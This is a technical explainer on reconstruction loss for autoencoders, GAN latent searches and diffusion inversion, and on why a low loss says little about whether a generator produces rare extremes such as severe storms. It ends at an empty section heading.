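Researchers use "reconstruction loss" for at least three quantities. All of them compare a real example with a model's copy of it. The copy can come from an autoencoder, from a search through a generator's latent vectors, or from running a diffusion model backwards, so the numbers aren't interchangeable.

### Copies from an autoencoder

An autoencoder uses an encoder E to compress an example x into a short code and a decoder D to reconstruct x from that code. Its reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over all pixels, ‖D(E(x)) − x‖², averaged over the examples.

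A variational autoencoder has this loss built into its training. In the form that Gu and colleagues give, training maximises, for each example x,

average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of latent vectors that the encoder assigns to x, the average is over z drawn from it, p(x|z) is the probability density that the decoder gives to x, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. If the decoder's distribution is normal with a fixed variance s², then log p(x|z) is −‖D(z) − x‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, so maximising it means minimising squared error. The KL term pulls the latent vectors towards the standard normal distribution, so that random draws from that distribution decode into plausible new examples. For one latent number with mean μ and standard deviation 1, the penalty is μ²/2, which is 0.5 when μ is 1 and 8 when μ is 4. Training therefore produces somewhat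 worse copies but keeps the latent vectors nearer zero. Gu and colleagues blame this trade-off, together with the normal decoder, for the blurry images that variational autoencoders often produce.

Many image generators produce the codes of a separately trained autoencoder instead of pixels. Researchers call such an autoencoder a tokenizer and usually judge it by several scores. *RPiAE* (2026), for example, reports these four:

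| Score | What it compares | Better |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Pixels of each copy and its original | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local structure of each copy and its original | Higher |
| LPIPS (a perceptual distance) | Features of each copy and its original | Lower |
| Reconstruction FID | Feature means and covariances of all copies and all originals | Lower |

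Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses squared error on a logarithmic scale. It equals 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the squared error averaged over all pixel values. With M = 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB.

*Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026) points out that reconstruction FID uses the same definition as ordinary FID. It therefore never compares a copy with its own original. A tokenizer that shuffled the pictures, returning a perfect copy of a different one each time, would score 0. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports a reconstruction FID of 0.67 on ImageNet, which is good evidence about the copies as a set but doesn't show whether any particular rare picture was reconstructed accurately.

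The scores can also disagree. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) left eleven existing tokenizers unchanged but found better codes for them, so an encoder's own code is evidently not always the best one available. PSNR changed by clearly more than chance for all eleven tokenizers, but only four improved when judged by DINOv2 features.

Better reconstruction often goes with better generation, and *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between them. Even so, the tokenizer that reconstructed best on nearly every data set gave the best generation only at strong compression. One likely reason is that reconstruction tests the decoder on codes of real images, while a generator supplies new codes. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) therefore adds an interpolated FID, computed on images decoded from points midway between the code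 of a validation image and that of a similar training image.

### Searching for the closest output

An ordinary GAN has no encoder to supply a latent vector for a real image, so researchers have to search for one. For test examples x₁ to x_m, latent-search reconstruction loss is

L = (1/m) × sum over i of min over z of ‖G(z) − xᵢ‖²

Xiang and Li (2017), in *On the Effects of Batch and Weight Normalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this loss to compare ways of stabilising GAN training. Earlier work had measured it on training images. Xiang and Li held out separate test images, reasoning that a generator that had only memorised its training set would fail to reproduce them. For each test image, their search goes as follows:

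1. Set all the numbers in z to zero. For faces there are 256 of them.
2. Generate G(z) and compute its squared error against the test image.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each latent number.
4. Move every latent number in the direction that lowers the error. The update rule, RMSProp, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a number moves by roughly 0.01 per step whether its gradient is large or small.
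5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and record the error that remains.

The generator stays fixed throughout the computation. Xiang and Li divide the error by the number of pixel values so that image size doesn't affect the loss. The scale of the pixel values still affects it, because storing them from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 doubles every difference and quadruples the loss.

The search stops after a set number of steps, even if the error is still falling. Xiang and Li used 50 steps on a few hundred images to monitor training, and 2,000 steps on 2,000 images for the final result. At 0.01 a step, 50 steps can change a latent number by at most about 0.5. More than 60% of values in a standard normal distribution are further from zero than that, so a 50-step search will often stop before reaching the right latent vector.

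Their results show how much the number of steps matters:

| Generator | Loss after 50 steps | Loss after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, variant of weight normalisation, 51,000 training iterations | 0.0140 | 0.0059 |
| The same, 700,000 iterations | 0.0205 | 0.0059 |
| CIFAR-10, no normalisation, 387,000 iterations | 0.0104 | 0.0034 |
| CIFAR-10, weight normalisation, 50,000 iterations | 0.0109 | 0.0035 |
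| CIFAR-10, weight normalisation, 500,000 iterations | 0.0142 | 0.0033 |

On faces, the longer-trained generator scored 46% worse after 50 search steps and no different after 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the generator in the last row went from worst of the three to best, overtaking the unnormalised one at around step 400. Xiang and Li acknowledge this as a weakness of the method. A short search partly measures how quickly the error falls, and a search stopped at 2,000 steps may not have finished.

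The loss depends on variety as well as image quality. When Xiang and Li kept training an unnormalised generator of faces, individual samples looked better on average but became more alike, and the loss rose. Bhatia and colleagues later adapted the procedure to rainfall maps.

### What squared error rewards

Squared error suits images in which everything has a fixed place. It works badly for things that can move, such as storms. Take a row of ten cells with a storm of 10 units in the fifth cell and no rain elsewhere, and compare three imperfect copies:

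- **The right storm, one cell away.** The fifth cell is 10 too low and the sixth 10 too high, so the error is 10² + 10² = 200.
- **No storm.** Only the fifth cell is wrong, and the error is 10² = 100.
- **A blurred storm, with 5 units in each of the two cells.** The error is 5² + 5² = 50.

The first copy has the largest error, although a forecaster would probably prefer it because its storm has the right peak and is nearly in the right place. Moving the storm five cells away would also give an error of 200, so squared error does not distinguish a near miss from a distant one. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, because a displaced storm counts once as a miss and once as a false alarm.

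Now suppose that the storm is equally likely to be in the fifth cell or the sixth, and a model must give a single answer, with a units in the fifth and b in the sixth. The expected error is

½[(10 − a)² + b²] + ½[a² + (10 − b)²]

Suppose a storm of 10 units is equally likely to hit either of two cells, and a model predicts a units in one and b in the other. The expected squared error, summed over both cells, is smallest at a = b = 5, where it equals 50. Predicting the full storm in either cell gives an expected error of 100. The best single prediction is therefore the average of the possible outcomes, which halves the peak and matches neither outcome. With ten equally likely cells, the best prediction is 1 unit in each.

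This averaging affects an autoencoder whenever its code doesn't record exactly where the storm is, because the decoder then has to output one map when several are possible. It doesn't affect a latent search in the same way, because the search compares G(z) with one known map. The search returns a blurred storm only if the generator can't put the full storm in the right cell, or if the search fails to find the latent vector that produces it.

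### Why a search stops short

A search can fail even when a perfect answer exists. In the same storm example, the generator might have two latent numbers, one for the storm's position and one for its strength. The search starts with a full-strength storm in the second cell, while the real one is in the fifth. Moving the storm to the third cell leaves the error at 200, but weakening it lowers the error at once. A search that follows the falling error therefore removes the storm and stops at 100, although the minimum is 0.

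The search for the latent vector z can stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error but a better answer exists further away. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that parts of z often get stuck this way after an unlucky start. The recorded loss can therefore be higher than the true minimum, but never lower.

Restarting the search from random latent vectors can show that the first search missed the minimum, if a later one reaches a lower error. Repeating a search from the zero vector can't show this, because it follows the same path each time. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019), Webster, Rabin and colleagues counted a search as successful if the mean squared error fell below 0.1. For one GAN, a single start succeeded on 67% of unseen test images, and the best of ten starts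 succeeded on 99%.

For images the GAN had generated itself, starting the search ten times instead of once raised the success rate from 67% to 96%. If each start had an independent 67% chance of success on every image, all ten would fail on only about one image in 65,000, so the remaining 4% must be unusually hard to find. If extreme images are among them, the search would overstate the loss most for the images of interest.

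A generator's own outputs also provide a direct check on the search, because their true minimum is zero, as *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes. Any error that remains is the fault of the search. Webster and colleagues give these median errors for generators of faces:

| Generator | Unseen real faces | Its own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (an early, small GAN) | 0.050 | 0.004 |
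| Progressive GAN (a larger one) | 0.034 | 0.018 |

If the search works as well on real faces as on generated ones, its failures account for little of DCGAN's error but about half of Progressive GAN's. That assumption may not hold, so subtracting one column from the other would be unreliable. On bedrooms, the search recovered none of a Progressive GAN's own outputs exactly, so the loss on real bedrooms would be a very poor measure of the generator.

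Better starting points help the search for the latent vector z. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, generated about 500 images for each target, started from the latent vector of the closest one, repeated the process about four times and kept the best result. This usually recovered the generator's own images, but the error on training images was about ten times as large, so most of that larger error probably comes from the generator. Restarts multiply the computation needed, and *GAN Inversion* (2021) notes that a stable result may require a prohibitive number of them. Training an encoder to guess z removes the dependence on a starting point, but *Diamond in the rough* (2021) warns that such encoders typically overfit their training data.

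In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) estimated a lower bound on a generator's smallest possible reconstruction error. They left out the generator's first few layers and searched over inputs to the later ones. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so their smallest error is no larger than the generator's. This search is easier, and on generated images it nearly always found the smallest error. When it does, a large remaining error shows that the generator can't produce the image, which an ordinary latent search can't establish.

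### Running a diffusion model backwards

If a diffusion model adds fresh random noise at each step, no single starting point determines the image. A deterministic sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) adds none, so the starting noise plays the part of z and researchers can try to recover it by reversing the steps. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one generation step as

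x_(t−1) = m x_t + n ε(x_t, t)

where x_t is the noisier image, x_(t−1) the cleaner one, ε the network's estimate of the noise, and m and n known numbers for that step. Solving for the noisier image gives

x_t = (x_(t−1) − n ε(x_t, t)) / m

The unknown x_t is on both sides of the equation. The standard method, DDIM inversion, puts the known x_(t−1) into the network instead. This is a good approximation only when the two are close, and the errors accumulate over the steps. Fixed-point methods repeatedly put the latest estimate of x_t back into the right-hand side. After recovering the noise, researchers run the model forwards again and compare the result with the original.

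Zeng and colleagues tested these methods on generated faces, for which they knew the true starting noise. Their own method uses a gradient search for the first step and fixed-point iteration for the rest.

| Method | Squared error of the noise | Squared error of the image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.80 | 0.029 | 1.5 seconds |
| AIDI (fixed-point) | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 15 seconds |
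| Zeng and colleagues' method | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 76 seconds |

AIDI reproduced the image about 1,500 times more accurately than DDIM inversion, but it started from noise that was further from the true noise. The noise error of 0.88 is hardly better than the error of about 1 that would come from guessing zero everywhere. The recovered noise also contained a visible outline of the person's head, which random noise would not. A nearly perfect reconstruction can therefore come from noise that the model would almost never sample.

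Many diffusion models generate codes that an autoencoder decodes into images, so the autoencoder adds a second source of error. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of 26.75 dB on 5,000 COCO photographs for the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Plain DDIM inversion of the whole model reached 14.10 dB, or roughly 18 times the squared error. With the autoencoder's ordinary codes, the best earlier methods came within 0.1 dB of the autoencoder alone, and also adjusting the codes raised the result to about 28 dB. The generator was the same in every case, so comparing two diffusion models by reconstruction error is fair only if the inversion works equally well on both.

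### Other ways to measure the error

Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare the features of the copy and the original, so they penalise blur more and small shifts less than pixel error does. When Chen, Liu and colleagues adjusted the codes to minimise absolute pixel error alone, PSNR rose from 26.65 to 29.16 dB, but the pictures became too smooth and LPIPS worsened from 0.055 to 0.106. Adding structural and perceptual terms lowered LPIPS to 0.031, with PSNR at 28.08 dB.

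Perceptual distances depend on an encoder, which may respond weakly to extremes, as with FID. They can also make the search for a latent code harder. Webster and colleagues found that a distance based on VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, either didn't improve reconstructions or made them worse. *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation* (2019) nevertheless uses perceptual features in its search, so the best choice probably depends on the generator.

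Computing squared error on logarithms, for example of 1 + rainfall, stops a few very wet cells from dominating the loss. But it also reduces the penalty for errors at the peak, so generating 128 mm instead of 160 mm adds about as much to the loss as generating 3.8 mm instead of 5 mm. Uncertain storms are flattened even more. For the storm that is equally likely to be in either of two cells, the best single answer falls from 5 units in each cell to √11 − 1, or about 2.3.

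Forecasters have developed spatial scores that give credit for near misses. The fractions skill score first marks the cells above a chosen threshold. It then computes the fraction of marked cells in a neighbourhood around each cell, for the forecast (f) and the observations (o), and compares the two:

score = 1 − sum of (f − o)² / (sum of f² + sum of o²)

With a threshold of 8 units and neighbourhoods of three cells, the storm in the right place scores 1. One cell away, the fractions differ by ⅓ in two cells, and the score is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67. The other two copies contain no cell above the threshold and score 0:

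| Copy | Squared error | Squared error of logarithms | Fractions skill score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right storm, one cell away | 200 | 11.5 | 0.67 |
| No storm | 100 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Blurred storm | 50 | 3.6 | 0 |

This ranking is closer to what a forecaster wants, but it depends on the choice of threshold and neighbourhood. A storm of 100 units would score the same as one of 10, since both exceed the threshold, so testing extremes requires several thresholds. Tolerating a shift is also wrong if the next cell drains into a different river. Because the score changes only when a cell crosses the threshold, a gradient search cannot use it. Researchers can still find z with squared error and apply the spatial score to the result, but the search may already have blurred or removed the storm.

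## What a low reconstruction loss shows about unseen extremes

Researchers sometimes test a generator on real extremes held out of training to show that it can go beyond its training data. If a latent search finds outputs close to these examples, the generator can't just be reproducing its training set, so it must have learned what extreme events look like in general. Bhatia and colleagues reason this way when they cite their model's lower reconstruction loss (0.0172 against 0.0292 for a standard GAN) and lower FID as evidence that it generalises better to unseen extremes.

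A generator can reproduce a held-out storm without having learned anything about storms. Suppose it takes 4,096 latent numbers and outputs them unchanged as the cells of a 64 by 64 map. Searching for the best latent numbers would reproduce every held-out storm exactly, for a loss of 0, although drawing them at random would give only noise.

Real generators use far fewer latent numbers, so they can't reproduce everything. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely several GANs could reproduce CIFAR-10 images. GANs with more latent numbers generally gave closer copies, and GANs with the same number gave nearly identical results even when they were trained by different methods. If two generators differ in how many latent numbers they use, the difference in their reconstruction loss is therefore partly due to that.

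### Within reach but almost never generated

A generator may almost never produce extremes, even if it has learned something about them. For example, suppose a generator has a single latent number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two outputs, G(z) = (z, 0), the first of which is the intensity of a storm. If the held-out extreme is (8, 0), a search finds that z = 8 reproduces it exactly. The reconstruction loss is therefore 0, although the generator would almost never draw a z that large.

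A standard normal variable exceeds 8 about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ draws. If real storms exceed 8 once in 1,000, the generator makes storms that large more than a trillion times too rare, even though its reconstruction loss is 0.

The point (0, 1), by contrast, has a loss of 1, although it is close to (0, 0), the generator's most typical output. The generator therefore has a lower reconstruction loss for a storm it will never produce than for a slight variation on its usual weather.

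The loss doesn't measure how often G produces an output, because the search uses G but not the distribution of z. Gu and colleagues describe HTGAN, a GAN that draws its latent numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution because a normal distribution limits its ability to generate extreme values. If z in the example came from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the same G would exceed 8 about once in 490 draws, but the reconstruction loss at (8, 0) would still be 0.

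### Models that reproduce unfamiliar inputs

Anomaly detection with autoencoders assumes that they reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. Engineers train an autoencoder on normal examples and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that something is wrong, such as a defect in a machine part. But autoencoders often reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so this method can miss anomalies.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct a point with an error of 0 however far the point is from the training data. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which the training data vary most and discards the rest, so it perfectly reconstructs any point that lies along the kept directions. Many non-linear networks can behave the same way beyond the edge of their training data, because no further units switch on or off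 there and the network becomes linear.

They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for unfamiliar images that it reproduced well. One image that looked like none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The search was designed to find such a failure, and the problem didn't appear in every training run. In another experiment, a region with low error but few training examples contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, so the low error there was appropriate. Low error alone therefore doesn't show whether an autoencoder has extrapolated correctly.

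Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained autoencoders on clean, high-quality photographs and tested them on photographs degraded by noise, blur, rain or underwater conditions. They measured how often a degraded photograph had a larger error than a clean one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Type of degradation | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Autoencoder with "push and pull" training |
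|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| All 16 tests, including noise | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

The plain autoencoder reconstructed almost everything well, with a PSNR of 63.0 dB on clean photographs and 62.7 dB on the most strongly blurred ones. The variational autoencoder's PSNR rose from 27.6 dB on clean photographs to 37.0 dB on blurred ones, so its squared error was nearly nine times lower on the images it should have reconstructed worse. Blurred images are easier to reconstruct because they contain less detail. For the same reason, a model might reconstruct a smooth, widespread downpour better than an ordinary day of scattered showers.

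The last column comes from a training method that uses deliberately damaged copies of the training photographs, including blurred and noisy ones but none with rain or underwater effects. The training pulls each reconstruction towards the clean original and pushes it away from the damaged copy. This worsened reconstruction, lowering PSNR on clean photographs to 43.4 dB, but made the autoencoder much better at distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The method guarantees this improvement only for damage similar to the kinds used in training. Applying it to rainfall would require examples of impossible storms that don't also train the model to reject real extremes.

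A latent search is a stricter test than an autoencoder's reconstruction, because the search is limited to images the generator can produce, while an autoencoder receives the image it has to copy. Friedman and Weiss still found similar behaviour with latent searches. They took a GAN trained only on photographs of blue herons and searched for its closest outputs to other images. Many photographs of sports cars had about the same error as photographs of herons. Plain-coloured images and some photographs of house numbers had smaller errors than herons.

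This GAN generates herons, not cars. When the target image showed a car, the search found an output with roughly the right background but no car. Squared error over the whole image falls when large areas are approximately right, and the search gets them approximately right for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

Developers can check for this by running the same search on maps that could not occur, such as real storms cut into blocks and rearranged. If the generator reproduces these maps as closely as it reproduces held-out storms, its low loss on the held-out storms is not evidence that it has learned how storms behave.

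### Better copies, worse generation

Image tokenizers, the autoencoders whose codes many image generators produce, give large-scale evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee good generation. In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) trained three tokenizers that differed in how many numbers they used to describe each position in the image. They then trained a smaller and a larger generator on each tokenizer, for the same number of passes through ImageNet.

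| Numbers per position | PSNR of copies (dB) | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, smaller generator | Generation FID, larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.76 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 26.75 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 28.57 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Each increase improved the copies but made the generated images worse. Yao and colleagues attribute the worse images to the difficulty of learning a large, unconstrained space of codes. When they also trained the tokenizer to keep its codes similar to DINOv2 features, the smaller generator's FID with 32 numbers fell from 31.90 to 19.93, while reconstruction FID rose from 0.24 to 0.33. The trade-off therefore depends on how the codes are organised as well as how many numbers they contain.

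Later work found the same pattern across different designs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, trained diffusion models on the codes of 13 published tokenizers. Better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores all correlated with worse generation, at roughly −0.7 to −0.85. Reconstruction FID had almost no linear relationship with generation FID.

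Reconstruction may favour codes that are far apart, because the decoder can then distinguish them easily. But diffusion models often produce codes that lie between those of training images. If the training images' codes are far apart, the decoder has not been trained on codes in the gaps and turns them into invalid images. Interpolated FID, which uses such in-between codes, had a correlation of about 0.85 with generation FID.

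The negative correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes worse generation. Eight of the 13 tokenizers had training goals besides reconstruction, mostly intended to help generation, and some of those goals probably made their reconstructions worse. The study of medical tokenizers described earlier found the opposite correlation. *HieraTok* (2025) reports a tokenizer that encodes images at several scales and improves both reconstruction and generation. *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) concludes that several properties of the codes together determine how easily a diffusion model can learn them.

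Still, better reconstruction has repeatedly come with worse generation. In *AlignTok* (2025), the tokenizer built on the encoder MAE had the best reconstruction and the worst generation of those compared. *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) reports that relaxing the reconstruction goal made copies less accurate but improved generation scores, although the version with better reconstruction still produced finer textures. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) offers a further explanation. A diffusion model makes errors of similar size in every direction of the code, but a decoder tolerates much smaller errors in some directions than in others. A decoder that makes sharp copies from exact codes can therefore produce a corrupted image when the code is slightly off.

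These studies measured the overall quality of generated photographs, not extremes, but they show that a decoder's ability to reproduce real images is poor evidence of how good the images a generator produces with it will be. The problem could be worse for extremes, because their codes have few neighbours.

### Putting probability back

Several methods add the missing information about how often a generator produces a given output. Three versions of the storm generator show how these methods differ. Suppose real storms follow the middle row of this table exactly.

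| Generator | Chance of exceeding 8 | Loss at (8, 0) | Penalised loss at (8, 0) | Average log-likelihood of real data | Bits needed at (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z, 0), too narrow | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0 | 5.82 | −3.81 | 36.9 |
| (2.6z, 0), correct | about 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.93 | −2.14 | 6.9 |
| (10z, 0), too wide | about 1 in 5 | 0 | 0.06 | −3.02 | 3.1 |

**A penalty on z.** Instead of minimising the squared error alone, a penalised search minimises

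‖G(z) − x‖² + λ‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each real example is a generator output plus normal noise of variance s², then setting λ = s² makes the search look for the most probable z given x. The table uses λ = 0.1.

The penalty separates the narrow generator from the correct one, but it gives the best score to the wide generator, which produces a severe storm in a fifth of its draws, because it penalizes rarity even when the event really is rare. A large penalty also weakens the storm that the search returns. With λ = 1, searching the narrow generator for a storm of intensity 8 returns one of intensity 4.

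A simpler repair is to keep the search unchanged and report the length of the z it finds. For 20 latent numbers, as in Bhatia and colleagues' model, 98% of random draws have a length between 2.9 and 6.1. A length of 9 or more occurs about once in 380 million draws, so a search that ended there would have found an output the generator almost never produces. Lengths below 1 are also rare, occurring about once in six billion draws. This matters for searches that start from the zero vector, as Xiang and Li's does.

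A latent vector of ordinary length can still produce a rare output. Suppose a generator with one latent number, z, produces a severe storm only when z is between 1 and 1.00001. A value of 1 is unremarkable, but z falls in that range only about once in 400,000 draws. A search returns a single point, which isn't enough to determine how often the storm occurs, because that frequency depends on the whole region of latent vectors that produces it.

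**Likelihood.** The likelihood of an example, p(x), is the probability density that the generator assigns to it. It takes account of the whole region:

p(x) = average of p(x|z) over random draws of z

A GAN's outputs usually occupy a thin sheet within the space of possible images, so the probability density at any image is either zero or infinite. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016), Wu, Burda and colleagues therefore add normal noise with a fixed variance s² to every output. In the table, s² is 0.1 and the log-likelihoods are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

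The correct generator now has the best score. The total probability must be 1, so the wide generator, which produces many severe storms, assigns too little density to ordinary weather. The correct generator scores best only if the average includes ordinary weather. At (8, 0) alone, the wide generator would again score higher, at −3.3 against −6.3.

Averaging over random draws is hopeless for an extreme that almost no draw comes near. Wu and colleagues use annealed importance sampling, which approaches the example in small stages:

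1. Draw z from the standard normal distribution and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise a setting β slightly. It starts at 0 and ends at 1, and at each stage the target distribution for z is proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^β.
3. Multiply the weight by the ratio of the new target to the old one at the current z.
4. Move z by random steps that suit the new target.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β reaches 1, then average the final weights over several runs to estimate p(x).

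They used 10,000 stages and 16 runs per example. To check accuracy, they applied the method to the models' own outputs, where they knew the true z and so could also compute an upper estimate. The upper and lower estimates agreed to within about 1.5 nats for five of six models and 10 nats for the sixth. This agreement doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on real data. The check is probably weakest for extremes, because a model that rarely generates them provides few to check.

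Likelihood also responds little to errors in frequency. One of the GANs produced 37 images of the digit 1 among 100 samples but only one 2. Wu and colleagues calculate that making digit classes ten times too rare or too common lowers the average log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats, while this GAN scored 364 nats below a comparable variational autoencoder. Making a one-in-1,000 event ten times too rare lowers the average by only 0.0014 nats, far less than the 5 to 9 nats of uncertainty in their test averages from the choice of 1,000 test images.

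Huang and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that produces garbage 99% of the time and draws from a good model the other 1%. Its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats worse than the good model's, because multiplying a density by 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 4.6.

If the generator can't produce an extreme example, that one example can dominate the average log-likelihood. If the closest output has a total squared error of 10 and the assumed noise variance is 0.001, the error lowers the example's log-likelihood by 10/(2 × 0.001) = 5,000 nats, which lowers the average over 1,000 examples by 5 nats. Halving the assumed standard deviation of the noise would increase that drop to 20 nats, with no change to the generator.

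The noise assumption also has large effects in practice. Wu and colleagues' best model scored 991 nats with the same noise variance for every pixel, while a variational autoencoder that could vary the noise from pixel to pixel scored at least 2,200. Such a model can raise its score simply by assigning little noise to pixels at the edge of a digit image, which are always nearly black.

Friedman and Weiss estimated likelihoods for more modern GANs. A GAN they trained on herons assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images of herons, and it favoured pictures with large flat areas. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a much better FID than an older GAN (1.88 against 8.7) but a worse log-likelihood (−7.27 against −6.68 bits per pixel value). A likelihood reported for a set of storms therefore needs to be compared with the likelihood of maps that are smooth but wrong.

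**Distortion against rate.** Huang and colleagues replace the single likelihood with a curve. For each setting β, they consider latent vectors distributed in proportion to

p(z) exp(−β‖G(z) − x‖²)

The distortion is the average squared error of the resulting outputs. The rate is the KL divergence of this distribution from the standard normal, which measures the information needed to steer the generator towards x. At a rate of 0, the outputs are random draws. As the rate grows without limit, the distortion falls to the latent-search loss, so reconstruction loss gives only the high-rate limit of the rate-distortion curve.

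The last column of the table gives the rate, in bits, at which each storm generator's average squared error at (8, 0) falls to 1. Each extra bit needed means roughly half the chance that a random draw from the generator comes that close. The narrow generator needs about 30 more bits than the correct one. The wide generator needs fewer than the correct one, which is also wrong, but only someone who knew the true frequency of such storms could tell.

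The curve can distinguish faults that look the same in a single number. The model that produced 99% garbage did almost as well as the undamaged one at high rates but much worse at low rates. When Huang and colleagues blurred a model's outputs instead, its results got worse at high rates and appeared to improve at low ones, because blurry outputs tend to have lower squared error. The curve comes from the same stages as annealed importance sampling, so it takes little more computation than one likelihood estimate. To test extremes, one would have to plot the curve for individual events, since an average over all the test data would hide them.

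### What a high loss can establish

A high loss is more informative than a low one. If no latent vector gives an output close to a particular storm, the generator will never produce that storm, however the latent vectors are distributed. A developer can therefore rule out a generator for a given case without estimating any probabilities. Wu and colleagues used reconstruction this way and found that their GANs failed to reproduce some handwritten digits, including some from the training set, which suggested that the models had missed whole varieties of digit.

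FID can't provide this evidence about a single storm. A generator could have an excellent FID and still be unable to produce anything like the flood of January 2014. A latent search for that event could reveal this failure.

A high loss counts as evidence only if the search is thorough. The search should use many starting points and be able to recover the generator's own most extreme outputs, since success on typical outputs doesn't show that it can find rare ones. A reconstructed storm in slightly the wrong place can have a large squared error, so the developer should also compare the peak, total and area of the rainfall before concluding that the generator can't produce the event.

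Researchers usually report the average loss over a test set, which hides most of this information. If 999 ordinary maps each have a loss of 0.01 and one extreme has a loss of 0.5, the average is 0.0105. A second generator that reproduced the extreme as accurately as the ordinary maps would have an average of 0.0100. Listing the loss for each extreme would make the difference obvious.

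## Scores that separate realism from coverage

A generator can fail by producing bad samples or by leaving out real ones, and a single distance doesn't distinguish these failures. On one feature, a generator whose standard deviation is 10% too small produces too few extremes and one whose standard deviation is 10% too large produces too many, yet both are at a Fréchet distance of 0.01 from the real data. Vashist and colleagues attribute the problem to symmetry, since the score is the same when the real and generated sets are swapped. KID, CMMD and MIND are also symmetric.

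This happens with real generators as well. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) compared several versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. Two versions had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken.

### Precision and recall

The remedy that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed is a pair of scores, precision for fidelity and recall for coverage. They compute them as follows:

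1. Pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through the encoder VGG-16.
2. Around each real image's features, draw a ball that reaches as far as its third-nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of those.

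Suppose a record contains ten storms, with totals of 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 27, 30, 35, 60 and 160 mm, and each storm's ball reaches only to its nearest neighbour. The ball around 20 mm runs from 19 to 21 mm. The 160 mm storm is 100 mm from its nearest neighbour, so its ball runs from 60 to 260 mm. Precision therefore rejects a generated storm of 18 mm, which is 2 mm from a real one, and accepts a storm of 250 mm, which is 90 mm from the nearest real one.

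The balls around real samples are larger in the tails of a distribution, because the points there lie farther apart. With 50,000 samples of a normally distributed feature, the third-nearest neighbour is typically about 0.00008 standard deviations away at the mean and about 0.2 at 4 standard deviations from it. Precision therefore accepts generated samples most easily in the tails, where they are hardest to check by other means.

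Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the large balls matter little for an average over many images, because few generated images land in them. Their realism score for a single image divides each real ball's radius by the generated image's distance from the ball's centre and takes the highest result. A score of 1 or more counts as realistic. Because the large balls could make this score "wildly inaccurate", they discarded the larger half of the balls. That is sensible for ordinary faces, but in the storm record it removes the extremes from the reference set, and an exact copy of the 160 mm storm gets a realism score of about 0.01.

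Even if the balls matched the region of generated images exactly, recall would barely fall when a generator missed the tail. If extremes make up 0.1% of the real images, missing all of them lowers recall by at most 0.001, and papers usually report recall to two or three decimal places. Recall also doesn't measure how often a generator produces each kind of image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that it "only measures the extent" of a distribution, so a generator that produced a 160 mm storm every week could have the same recall as one that produced it at the right rate.

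### Density and coverage

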